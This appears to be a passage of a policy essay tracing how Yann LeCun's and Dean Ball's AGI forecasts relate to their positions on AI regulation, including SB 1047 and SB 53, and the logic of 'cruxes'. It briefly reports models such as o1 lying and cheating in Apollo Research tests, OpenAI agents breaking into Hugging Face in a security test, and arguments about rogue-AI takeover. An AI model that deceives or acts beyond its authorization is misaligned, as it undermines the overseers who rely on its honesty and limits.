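In Delhi on February 19, 2026, the moderator Maria Shakil of India Today asked LeCun whether humanity was on a path to creating the smartest mind it had ever known, and whether that would happen "in our lifetime". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he replied that it might happen in the lifetime of some people in the room, and "possibly not in mine". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) instead presented "Possibly not in mine" as his answer to whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term.

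He was 65, so he was allowing that superintelligence could be decades away. That forecast covers a longer period than a denial about the next few years and concerns a higher milestone than human-level AI, so it is not directly comparable with his earlier estimates. Later in the conversation (also on Dailymotion), he said that AI was "still very far" from that point, then that "we're getting close", and that he could see the end of the tunnel. He firmly ruled out only the next two years. At another Indian event that month, he said there was "no doubt" that superintelligence would come, though not through language models, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*.

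At Brown University on April 1, 2026, LeCun said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that it was almost certainly much harder than people think. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week a few months later, he ruled out human-level AI within two or three years and said it would take "much longer". By November 30, in Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he was still arguing that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence.

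Converting these horizons into dates makes the pattern easier to see.

| When LeCun said it | Milestone | Earliest arrival he allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | AGI | After December 2028 |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI | March 2034 |
| December 2024 | AI smarter than people | December 2029 |
| July 2025 | A good path to human-level AI | July 2030 |
| April 2026 | Human-level AI | After April 2031 |

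Except in March 2024, the earliest date LeCun will consider has stayed about five years away or slightly more, so it has moved later over time. In December 2024 he allowed for AI smarter than people by the end of 2029 or 2030, but in April 2026 he did not expect human-level AI by April 2031 even in the best case. These statements conflict slightly, though the difference may only be phrasing. If he did revise his forecast, he moved it later, while most other forecasters moved theirs earlier.

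LeCun is therefore a better example of the change Toner described, in which a long timeline came to mean 10 or 20 years, than of a skeptic whose forecast shortened sharply. In 2025 he thought human-level AI was possible within a decade, a timeline that people once considered a reason to start preparing, and he opposed regulating the research that might lead to it.

### Rules for products but not for research

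LeCun's policy view has changed far less than his forecasts. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he told Wired in 2023 that regulating AI research and development made no sense, and that companies using AI in an industry such as pharmaceuticals would already have to follow that industry's rules. Before the British government's AI safety conference that November, he told the Financial Times that regulating research could be counterproductive and lead to regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape rules to their own advantage. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he called the leading companies "incredibly arrogant" for claiming that only they could develop AI safely.

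He also signed an open letter to President Biden objecting to the 2023 executive order on AI. He told Swisher that much of the order was reasonable, as were the privacy protections in the European Union's AI Act, but he rejected a computing-power threshold above which a developer would need a license or "authorization of some kind". Biden's order instead required developers above its threshold to report to the government, a much lighter duty than getting a license.

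LeCun lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, endorsed it. In an interview, Kara Swisher read out his claims that regulating research and development would have "apocalyptic consequences" and that "delusional" think tanks were promoting an illusion of existential risk. When she asked what restrictions he would accept, he said none on research. But he supported bans on mass face recognition in public places and wanted safety rules built into any domestic robot that handles a knife.

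This distinction explains why he could call himself a supporter of regulation and still fight SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on developers before they began training a model. Thompson pointed out that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI had minimal regulation. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also has to pass tests and get government approval, but that chatbots do not because the risk of major harm from them is small. On this view, rules would hardly ever apply to the general-purpose models that frontier regulation covers, because training them counts as research and releasing them to the public is considered harmless.

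In a 2026 UN speech, LeCun turned to the question of who may have access to AI. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes the speech, in which he called the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons "very widely overstated" and compared security limits on access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. In Seoul on October 12, he opposed calls to slow AI down, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He held the same position in 2025, when his forecasts were most optimistic, and in 2026, when they leaned later.

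### The limits of language models

LeCun's best-known reason for calm is his belief that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He told Thompson that they fall short in persistent memory, reasoning, planning and understanding the physical world.

Part of LeCun's argument is that by age four, a child has taken in as much information through vision as the largest models get from all the public text on the internet. He also argues that a language model does the same amount of work for each token (a word or piece of a word) however hard the question, while people think longer about harder problems, mostly by imagining situations rather than by writing. Finally, he argues that language is easy to predict because it is a string of symbols from a finite list, whereas systems trained to predict every detail of a video fail because most of the details are unpredictable.

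LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It converts video into an abstract representation and predicts within it, ignoring details such as the texture of a carpet. He thinks a system like this could learn how the world behaves and work out the consequences of an action before taking it.

Reasoning models have weakened the point about computation because, although they still do fixed work per token, they can write thousands of tokens before answering a hard question. LeCun now makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In his UN speech he granted that models could invent new things there "a little bit", which looks like an understatement beside the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026, one of the results in Todd's comparison of forecasts with outcomes. The exception matters more than he allows, because AI researchers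 spend much of their time on code and mathematics. LeCun argues that self-improvement barely extends to other domains. Even so, AI systems that are good at programming might help someone find the new architecture he is waiting for.

LeCun could also be right about language models and wrong to expect a long wait. Fortune (2025) reported in March that most academics appeared to share his doubt that companies could reach human-level AI just by enlarging these models. Hassabis agrees that AGI will need something more, perhaps one or two breakthroughs, yet in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. LeCun argues mainly that a breakthrough is necessary, which does not show how soon one will come.

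AI also doesn't have to reach human level to do the harm that frontier laws address, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. LeCun told Swisher that people had "incredibly inflated" such dangers, and that open language models had been available for years without anything really bad happening. That was decent evidence about the models of 2024, but weaker evidence about those of 2025, when several developers could no longer rule out the biological danger.

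Of LeCun's reasons, this one depends most on how soon he expects human-level AI. He would have to give it up if he came to believe that language models were about to reach that level.

### Safety by design

LeCun also expects human-level AI to be safe when it arrives. He proposes "objective-driven AI", which searches for actions that achieve a goal while respecting a set of guardrails. One guardrail might be to obey people, and another to disobey anyone who wants to hurt others. He compares guardrails to laws, except that people can choose to break laws and an objective-driven system could not break its guardrails. He also doesn't think intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He told Lex Fridman that orangutans are nearly as smart as people but lack that desire because they are not a social species.

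LeCun told Thompson that an AI system was about as likely to endanger people as the next jetliner was to blow up. By October 2026, a headline read *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). These claims are about conditional risk, meaning how dangerous AGI would be if it were built. Anyone who thinks that risk is near zero has little reason to support early rules, even if they expect AGI soon.

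LeCun's jetliner comparison helps his critics as much as it helps him. Thompson argued that aviation is safe in a world of mandatory inspections and certification. LeCun credits decades of patient engineering, but those engineers worked under regulators. When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, LeCun agreed that there would be some, but said designers would correct the guardrails as they went. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that a slight mistake would kill everyone. This approach works if every early mistake is survivable. Swisher replied that if he was wrong, he was "going to be real wrong".

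The guarantee is also incomplete, because a system that cannot break its guardrails is only as safe as those guardrails. LeCun admitted to Thompson that designing them is "not a solved problem", though he considers it feasible.

It also does not cover the systems that companies are selling now. LeCun told Fridman that language models are not controllable, and he told Swisher that the design of current AI is to some extent "intrinsically unsafe". At Brown he warned that it might be dangerous to let AI agents act when they cannot predict the results. He sounded more relaxed in Seoul, where he said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If his earlier descriptions were right, the case for leaving today's developers alone depends on their models being too weak to do much damage.

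LeCun's argument depends partly on how quickly AI improves, but not on how many years away human-level AI is. He expects AI to reach the level of a rat or a cat before it reaches ours, which would give engineers time to learn. Gradual progress would provide that time even if human-level AI were ten years away, but a sudden leap in 2050 would not.

LeCun also argues that nobody can make a machine safe before they have a design for it. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he already thought it "a little too abstract" to ask how to design the objectives of an autonomous system that nobody knew how to build. Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic* quotes his May 2024 reply to a departing OpenAI researcher who considered control of superhuman AI urgent. He wrote that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He told Swisher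 that asking how to make such a system safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in the 1920s, before anyone had invented one.

This is the closest LeCun comes to the claim that regulation can wait because AGI is far off. But his condition for starting safety work is a design, and AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to work on one. If he is convinced of a good path by 2031, his objection will no longer apply by his own standard, perhaps years before human-level AI exists. Safety work would then be timely, but he could still oppose regulation. He told Fridman that AI needs no special safety provisions because better systems will be safer. His argument for waiting is also weak against the parts of SB 1047 that developers could follow without a design for human-level AI, such as securing a model against theft.

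### Open models and concentrated power

LeCun worries most that a few companies will control what people know. He expects AI assistants to supply nearly all of our information. If they all come from a handful of firms on the American West Coast or in China, he thinks those firms' languages, values and political biases will reach everyone. He wants open models that any country, company or university can adapt, for the same reason that democracies need many newspapers. He told Swisher that rules on research would make open models too risky for any company to distribute.

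Critics reply that criminals and hostile states can adapt open models too. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can monitor its use or take it back. In November 2026, LeCun responded to a video of that testimony. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him accusing Amodei of exaggerating the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

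LeCun is right that outside academics can hardly do safety research on a model they cannot run and modify. He also argues that open software is safer because more people look for bugs and fix them faster. That comparison is weaker, because software users install fixes they want, but someone planning a cyberattack would keep the old model. Thompson raised the concern that China's DeepSeek had learned from Meta's open Llama models. LeCun answered that closing research would only delay rivals and would also slow the West. Supporters of safety rules may want a delay if it gives people time to prepare defenses.

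How much a law threatens open models depends on its provisions. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, which was a serious concern for open-model developers because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. SB 53 has no such ban and exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so it is hard to see it as a way to protect large firms from small ones. LeCun's worry about regulatory capture applies more strongly to licensing than to a requirement to publish a safety framework.

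This reason doesn't depend on a long timeline. If human-level AI were only a few years away, LeCun would have more cause to fear that three companies would own it, and his critics more cause to fear an irreversible release.

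## What counts as unchanged opposition: Dean Ball from SB 1047 to SB 53

LeCun opposed rules for research but accepted them for products, so it would be misleading to call him simply an opponent of regulation. Whether someone's opposition has lasted also depends on what they opposed. Someone who dislikes one bill may want a better one, someone who rejects a type of rule will object to it in any bill, and someone who wants the state to stay out will object to every type of rule.

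Five types matter most in the debate over frontier regulation:

- Disclosure rules make developers publish their safety plans or report serious incidents.
- Audit rules bring in outsiders to check that developers do what they promised.
- Liability rules make developers pay for harm they did not take enough care to prevent.
- Binding safety standards specify precautions, or forbid the release of models that fall short.
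- Licensing makes developers get permission before they train or release a model.

A person's policy view is unchanged if they give the same answer about the same type of rule at both dates. Opposing a strong bill and later supporting a weak one does not prove a change, because the person might have supported the weak one all along. Proving a change requires evidence that they would have rejected the weak bill earlier or would accept the strong one now.

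Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 in 2025, a change he attributes partly to reasoning models. His forecast and his policy views both changed less than this suggests, so he isn't a clear example of a skeptic who shortened his forecast and changed his policy views as a result.

### Ball's case against SB 1047

Ball began writing about SB 1047 as soon as its text came out in February 2024. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he objected that the bill put its main burden on developers before they had trained a model. They would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, or work under state supervision. The first draft also covered any model that performed as well as the largest ones, however little it cost to train. Ball expected the bill to cover startups and effectively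 outlaw new open models.

Ball had GPT-4 write a phishing email to show how hard it would be to give such a certificate. The prompt, in broken English, was from a supposed IT director of a wastewater plant who needed all employees to reset their passwords. Because the request looks innocent, a developer could hardly promise that its model would never help a hacker this way.

These objections have nothing to do with when AGI will arrive, but another one does, at least indirectly. In April, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published an email from Ball as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). In it, he dismissed two of the bill's scenarios, a model committing crimes by itself and a model getting out of the facility that houses it, as "science fiction, codified in law".

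The bill became weaker over the summer. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in accident law, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" that earlier drafts required. Ball told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the last amendments were productive and had left him "moderately opposed".

Ball's writing at the time was harsher. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that his main criticisms had hardly changed since February. He expected the bill's new state board to lack expertise and to come under pressure from teachers, lawyers, doctors and others whose work AI threatened. He thought the bill required developers to meet safety standards that did not exist, and that its liability rules would make open frontier models difficult or impossible in the future. He may have softened in the weeks that followed,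 or later remembered his position as milder than it was.

The same post shows that Ball did not oppose all frontier regulation. He had found Anthropic's proposed amendments sensible and had hoped for a compromise. As he read them, a developer's liability for a disaster caused by its model would have depended largely on the quality of its safety plan. That is arguably a heavier duty than anything in SB 53, and Ball was open to it before the first reasoning model came out.

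Ball also said he would change his mind if models became so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing was wildly irresponsible. In that case, he wrote, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to reduce the harm. He did not think models were that dangerous in August 2024, but he promised to update if new evidence appeared. As in his essay on the timing of regulation, he put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters.

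### What o1-preview changed

OpenAI released o1-preview about a month after the amendments. Ball responded the following week in *An Extraordinary Alien*, before Newsom had decided on SB 1047. He wrote that he still expected "truly transformative AI" by the end of the decade and was more confident of this than ever. By that term he meant AI that could automate scientific research, complex software engineering and much else.

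The word "still" matters because Ball was already expecting AI of this kind within about six years while he was fighting SB 1047. His date did not move when o1-preview came out, so his forecast did not shorten by the test applied to LeCun, but he became surer of it. That can matter as much as an earlier date, because someone who raises their estimate of the chance of arrival by 2030 from 40% to 70% has more reason to hurry, even if they always thought 2030 was the most likely year.

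Yet the first policy lesson Ball drew from the new models counted against the bill. One of them, o1-mini, seemed quite small, but it beat much larger models on a mathematics exam for talented high school students. Ball doubted that either released model had used enough computing power in training to fall under SB 1047. Performance now also depended on how much computing power a model used while answering a question. He argued that a government would have to monitor everyone's use of AI to police that. He concluded that regulating models in advance might not work at all.

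For Ball, the same piece of evidence made the dangers more believable and one of the main legal tools less useful.

Ball turned toward disclosure over the next three months. The day after the veto, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called Newsom wise and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements. He thought a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible.

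Soon afterward he proposed four transparency measures with Daniel Kokotajlo, who was much more worried about catastrophe. One, set out in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, would have developers tell the public when they first saw a model reach a major new capability, without revealing how they had achieved it. Ball and Kokotajlo said companies could adopt each measure voluntarily or legislators could require it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes their argument that deliberative regulation "is simply impossible" if the public has no idea what companies are building. Casper and colleagues defend transparency rules on similar grounds.

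By December 2024, Ball had spent several days with the full version of o1. In *Thresholds*, he predicted that progress over the next 18 to 24 months would be faster than over the last. He also discussed Apollo Research's finding that leading models, o1 most of all, would lie and cheat when their goals differed from the user's. Ball noted that the tests were contrived, with prompts telling the model to achieve its goal at all costs, but he called the result "troubling". He trusted the companies to muddle through for now, but he also favored transparency laws for them, nine months before Newsom signed one, SB 53.

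Ball then spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Before he went, he and Ramakrishnan had argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Ball prefers spending on research and development as the trigger. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Ball likes this measure because such spending is tax-deductible, so companies track it carefully and are more inclined to overstate it than to hide it.

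Ball supported SB 53 even though it kept SB 1047's computing-power threshold, which he had tried to get rid of and expected to become outdated.

### Superintelligence within ten years, probably under control

Ball gave his most detailed forecast to 80,000 Hours on September 24, 2025, five days before Newsom signed SB 53. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, and thought AI was on course to reach it in five to ten years, perhaps a little longer. He defined superintelligence as AI that is robustly better than people in all cognitive domains, and distinguished it from a godlike machine that can do anything as soon as it thinks of it. He expected AI to outdo the best humans in one to ten years, depending on the field.

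This forecast is for a higher milestone than the 2024 one, so its later dates do not show that Ball had become more skeptical or that his timeline had shortened. He did say he had been slightly too optimistic about the training method behind o1 and had "corrected down a little bit".

Ball thought it unlikely that a model would go rogue and turn on humanity, though he did not put the chance at zero. He argued that wars are expensive and destroy value, and that the most successful conquerors of modern times have been companies. In his view, an AI that wanted power would therefore do better to create enormous economic value than to stage an uprising. He also expected the physical world to slow any takeover, since some nuclear submarines now in service will not retire until the 2050s.

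The argument from incentives is weaker than it sounds, because an AI has reason to prefer trade to war only while people still have something to trade or the strength to resist, and Ball himself thinks people could lose much of their economic role. He also conceded that it would be hard to tell whether an AI creating wealth was safely under control or serving its own purposes.

Ball is nevertheless more worried than LeCun. He takes AI-assisted bioweapons seriously and doesn't think suing the terrorist afterward is an adequate answer. He worries that an AI company worth $50 trillion would have far too much power. He can also imagine an economy in which a few people collect rents while the rest are left with care work, religious work and sex work, because AI does everything else better. Wiblin asked how someone with these fears could oppose most attempts to govern AI.

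### Waiting until the problem has a shape

Ball answered that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules steer later choices and are hard to undo. A law written before anyone understands the technology could help bring about the outcome its drafters feared.

Ball used open models as an example. Like LeCun, he thinks they may protect people against concentrated power, and a law aimed at rogue AI could wipe them out. He acknowledged that open models might be terrible, and said that nobody knew enough yet to decide. He also couldn't tell whether AI companies would come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, the monopoly that once controlled American oil refining.

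Another example was continual learning, an AI system's ability to pick up new skills while it works. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a very large working memory, which would require little change to today's approach to governance. Or they might build models that rewrite their own weights while in use, which would make a safety test done before release much less useful for predicting how the model behaves a month later. Ball did not want to commit the law to either possibility.

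He also expects that once AI threatens teachers, actors or therapists, their organizations will use any government power within reach to protect their jobs. A regulator set up to prevent pandemics could end up deciding whether schools may use AI tutors. He sees little point in extending today's aging agencies to cover AGI, because he expects AGI to transform government itself.

Wiblin objected that if legislators wait until the problem is clear, the danger may already have arrived, and they may not be able to put rules and institutions in place in time. He argued that passing rules a little early would also let governments see how the rules work and improve them each year. He added that there will never be a perfect moment to act because the technology will keep changing.

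Ball's forecast gives the objection some force. Suppose his median for superintelligence is seven and a half years, the middle of his range, with the same chance of arrival every year. If a replacement law takes three years, there is a 24% chance that superintelligence arrives first. AI could also become dangerous before it reaches superintelligence.

Ball replied that a democratic government is meant to be reactive, with exceptions for well-defined threats such as quantum computers. Experts know that a large enough quantum computer would break existing encryption, and they know how to replace that encryption, so the government set new standards in advance. He put parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class. For AI systems as a whole, he might be 60% or 70% confident in his picture of the future. That was enough for him to bet his own money, but not to impose policies on millions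 of people.

Wiblin compared this to a doctor who would choose one treatment for himself and recommend another to his patient. Ball said he would not impose his guesses even if he were emperor of the world, because he distrusted his intuitions and thought everyone should distrust theirs.

This explains why a mistaken law is harmful, but Ball never said how he would recognize the last safe moment to legislate. In his example of continual learning, the answer might become clear only when a company was already running such a model internally. On the other hand, Wiblin hoped governments would improve the rules every year, which he admitted they tend not to do.

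Ball also argued that the veto had done little harm, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence, because the bill's supporters wanted protection against rare disasters, and most of them would also have expected a year without one.

The argument applies much more to some types of rule than others. An agency acquires staff and allies, and companies build their products around binding standards, so both are hard to remove. A duty to publish a safety plan rules out few later options. Ball accepted "small things now" for this reason, and he counted transparency among the measures that would help in almost any future.

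A shorter forecast can even strengthen his case for waiting to create an agency. The possibility that AGI will make the agency obsolete is a reason to wait if AGI is close, but not if it is 50 years away.

### Recursive self-improvement and the move to OpenAI

Ball tested his position against a more extreme possibility in February 2026, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex and reported that its engineers had used early versions to debug the model's own training. Ball described a range of outcomes from automated research. At the low end, noticeably better models would arrive every month or two, instead of every three or four months as they did then. At the high end, an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence within a few months to two years of automated research starting in earnest. He considered both "live possibilities" and thought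 something in between was most likely.

Ball then noted that American law had no security standards for frontier models, no testing requirements for AI engineered by other AI, and no specific limits on what companies could do with the results of recursive self-improvement. He did not want legislators to fill these gaps "at this time". He granted that such standards might be important, but he doubted that officials could design any of them well and thought that trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also thought better AI would make better standards possible later.

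In 2024 Ball objected to SB 1047 because he thought the dangers it addressed were speculative and that the state would regulate them badly. By 2026 he had largely dropped the first objection but kept the second. He had mocked the bill's scenarios as science fiction, but later wrote that AI policy had "firmly entered its 'science fiction' era".

Ball wanted more than SB 53 provides. The law requires developers to follow their safety plans, but nobody checks whether they do. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having an auditor check them. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, an advocacy group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and no trusted third party could settle the dispute. Ball proposed that private organizations, overseen by the federal government, verify developers' claims. Legislators could require this, or insurers could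 make it a condition of coverage. He put the average cost of a public company's financial audits at under 0.1% of its revenue.

He warned that developers might capture the verifiers, or that verification might turn into box-checking. He disclosed that he held a small stake in an AI insurance startup and was an unpaid adviser to a group that works on verification. In August 2024 he had written that audits might be a good idea in the long run and were the federal government's responsibility, so the proposal developed a view he already held.

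On June 18, 2026, Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World*, posted by the Foundation for American Innovation, that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. Strict rules would bind OpenAI, which is a reason to read his later statements with some care, but he had taken most of these positions before he joined.

In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from the same month, Ball clearly did shorten a forecast. He now expected robots to master dexterous manipulation in about eight months, because AI models that simulate the physical world had suddenly improved so much. He did not respond by asking for rules on robots. He couldn't imagine such models raising the kind of national security concerns that language models do, and he was more hopeful about open models in robotics than elsewhere.

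Ball still expected recursive self-improvement to bring fairly continuous progress in AI research. But he was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission promise not to treat a narrow agreement among developers to slow down as an illegal cartel. He was more alarmed by the government's plan for classified testing of unreleased models, because it would leave decisions about AI to a small group of officials.

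In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published in August, Ball (2026) called concentrated power the largest and most serious long-run risk. He argued that governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and that AI could free them from that need. He also wrote that a small class of risks requires collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and Ball cited the incident as proof that agents can act in ways their operators neither foresee nor authorize. He sounded less dismissive of rogue AI than he had a year earlier, though he gave no new probability.

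He went further in September. In an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, he said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which employees of leading AI companies urged governments to work out how they could slow AI development if they wanted to. He suggested that developers might pace advances in intelligence for six to 12 months while they worked on making models easier to monitor. He also warned that a badly designed power to slow AI could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab".

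Ball's position therefore depends on the type of rule.

| Type of rule | Ball's view in 2024 | Ball's view in 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Criticized SB 1047's version, favored transparency laws by December | Supported SB 53 |
| Audits | Perhaps useful eventually, if federal | Wants private verifiers under federal oversight |
| Liability | Opposed SB 1047's provisions | Still called them premature, but values ordinary lawsuits |
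| Binding safety standards | Opposed, because no accepted standards existed | Opposed for now, because officials would design them badly |
| A central AI regulator | Opposed | Opposed |
| Power to slow development | Objected that SB 1047's first draft would slow AI | Wants governments to work out how, with strict limits |

### Why Ball supported SB 53

Ball has given three explanations for supporting SB 53 after opposing SB 1047: o1-preview, the difference between the bills, and a better understanding with people in AI safety. He did not rank them, and they overlapped in time.

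The difference between the bills could alone account for Ball's support. SB 53 met all three main objections he made in August 2024. It set no safety standard of its own, left out the liability rules that he thought threatened open models, and created no frontier AI board. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Management, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Ball had already welcomed Anthropic's amendments, so he might well have accepted a bill like SB 53 before o1-preview existed.

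The new capabilities also mattered, if Ball's account is right. He said that after using o1 a little he could see superhuman coding or mathematics coming, and that this "changes things significantly". He had promised to act on this kind of evidence. But the same models also made him more hostile to compute thresholds, and he kept supporting SB 53 after deciding that he had overrated the method behind the models.

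The better relations between the two camps are harder to measure. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier described SB 1047 as a litmus test for membership of the AI safety community. Ball and Kokotajlo worked together despite that division, and agreed on what companies should disclose even though they disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to be.

Ball's claim that catastrophic risk was too speculative to legislate about weakened as he grew more confident that powerful AI was close, even though his predicted date stayed about the same. His opposition to binding standards and a central regulator did not change with his forecast. It rests on his distrust of government and his fear of locking in a mistake, so he held to it while expecting superintelligence within about ten years, and again when he thought an intelligence explosion might be near. The clearest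 sign that his distrust has limits is that in 2026, as AI began to automate AI research, he showed interest in slowing AI.

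## How to test whether a forecast supports a policy conclusion

Ball kept opposing a central AI regulator as he grew surer that powerful AI was close, which suggests that his opposition never depended on its being far away. A person's conclusion depends on a premise if they would give up the conclusion on giving up the premise. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require changing one belief and keeping everything else the same. A rough test is to see whether a skeptic's policy view changes when their forecast shortens.

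The test is whether a skeptic's opposition to a law depends on their forecast. The written argument for waiting may require AGI to be distant, but a skeptic who makes that argument might oppose the law just as firmly if they expected AGI soon.

### Cruxes

In the rationalist community, a network of people around the website LessWrong who try to reason better, a "crux" is a premise that a conclusion depends on. In an example from the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, someone might work on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades, and move to another problem if they stopped expecting it. Similarly, a skeptic who opposes frontier regulation because they think AGI is far off would drop that opposition if they came to expect AGI soon.

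The term comes from a technique for settling disagreements. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of a handbook from the Center for Applied Rationality, Sabien advises two people who disagree to look for a factual claim on which both of their views depend, and then investigate it. Suppose someone supports school dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and blur class differences, and good evidence shows that the codes do neither. The person may stop supporting dress codes or discover that they had other reasons all along. A skeptic who shortens a forecast and still opposes regulation may likewise have discovered that they had other reasons for opposing it.

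Someone who changes their mind about a crux may become undecided instead of switching sides. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* gives the example of a business owner who hears that a project would bankrupt the company, which is reason enough to reject it. If the claim turns out to be false, the owner becomes undecided. Similarly, a skeptic who opposed a bill because of their forecast might become unsure about the bill when the forecast changes, and an observer looking only for an endorsement would miss that shift.

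A premise can also pass the test without being the person's reason for the conclusion. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes a man who thought that advertising destroys value, and who said he would change his mind if beer commercials turned out not to. He held the view for other reasons, but beer commercials were the example he felt surest about, so being wrong about them would have made him doubt the rest. A skeptic might similarly treat a long timeline as a sign that AI is an ordinary technology that ordinary law can handle. If AGI looked close, they would doubt that AI was ordinary and might drop their opposition to regulation, even though the date was never their reason for it.

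*Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017) argues that cruxes are rare because reasonable people usually base their views on hard questions on many considerations. Someone who lost their best argument about the existence of God, or about Britain's top tax rate, would often become less confident without changing sides. If policy views work like this, a forecast can contribute to someone's opposition without being decisive. A skeptic who was 90% sure that a bill was bad and is now 60% sure still opposes it, so the test shows no change.

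*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were skeptical of AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning events that would change their estimates of the risk by 2100, and the project measured how much each would change them. In a worked example, a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% considers some event 20% likely. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The event would more than triple the skeptic's estimate, but the skeptic would still think catastrophe was very unlikely.

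### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers have studied the same problem in the theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the relation between a reason and a belief held for that reason. A skeptic may know five good arguments against a bill but oppose it for none of those reasons. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) calls a belief like that merely "justifiable" because the person has good enough reasons for it but has not connected the belief to them.

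A belief can also have a cause that isn't a reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, who has groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion. Bobby has a bad reason for his belief, while Jessie has no reason for hers, even though the lesion explains them. A forecast can likewise cause a policy view without being a reason for it. Suppose a researcher's well-known long timeline gets them a seat on a technology company's advisory board, where they absorb their colleagues' dislike of regulation. The forecast helped cause their opposition to regulation, but it isn't their reason for it, and they would still oppose regulation if the forecast changed.

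Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the basis of a belief. On causal accounts, the reason must produce or sustain the belief. On doxastic accounts, the person need only consider the reason a good one for the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also lists a dispositional account, which closely resembles the counterfactual test. On this account, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason.

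These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same skeptic. Suppose someone sincerely believed in 2023 that AGI was 40 years away and that this was a good reason not to legislate, but would have opposed legislation anyway. They opposed it partly because of the forecast on a doxastic account, but not on the dispositional account. "Carry" has only the narrower, counterfactual meaning here, so saying that a forecast did not carry someone's view does not imply that they misreported their reasons.

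### Three opponents of the same bill

A hypothetical bill would make frontier developers hire outside auditors. Ana, Ben and Carla oppose it, and all three tell a reporter that AGI is 30 years away.

Ana opposes a frontier AI bill because she thinks that AGI is far off and that legislators will know enough to write a better bill in ten years. Her opposition depends on both the forecast and the expectation of a better bill. If AGI were close, waiting would be too dangerous, and if the later bill would be no better, there would be no reason to wait.

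Ben also thinks AGI is far off, but he believes too that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees will never criticize them. Either belief alone would make him oppose the bill. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle that could hold the table up alone. If Ben comes to expect AGI in five years, he will still oppose the bill, even though his earlier forecast was a real reason for opposing it.

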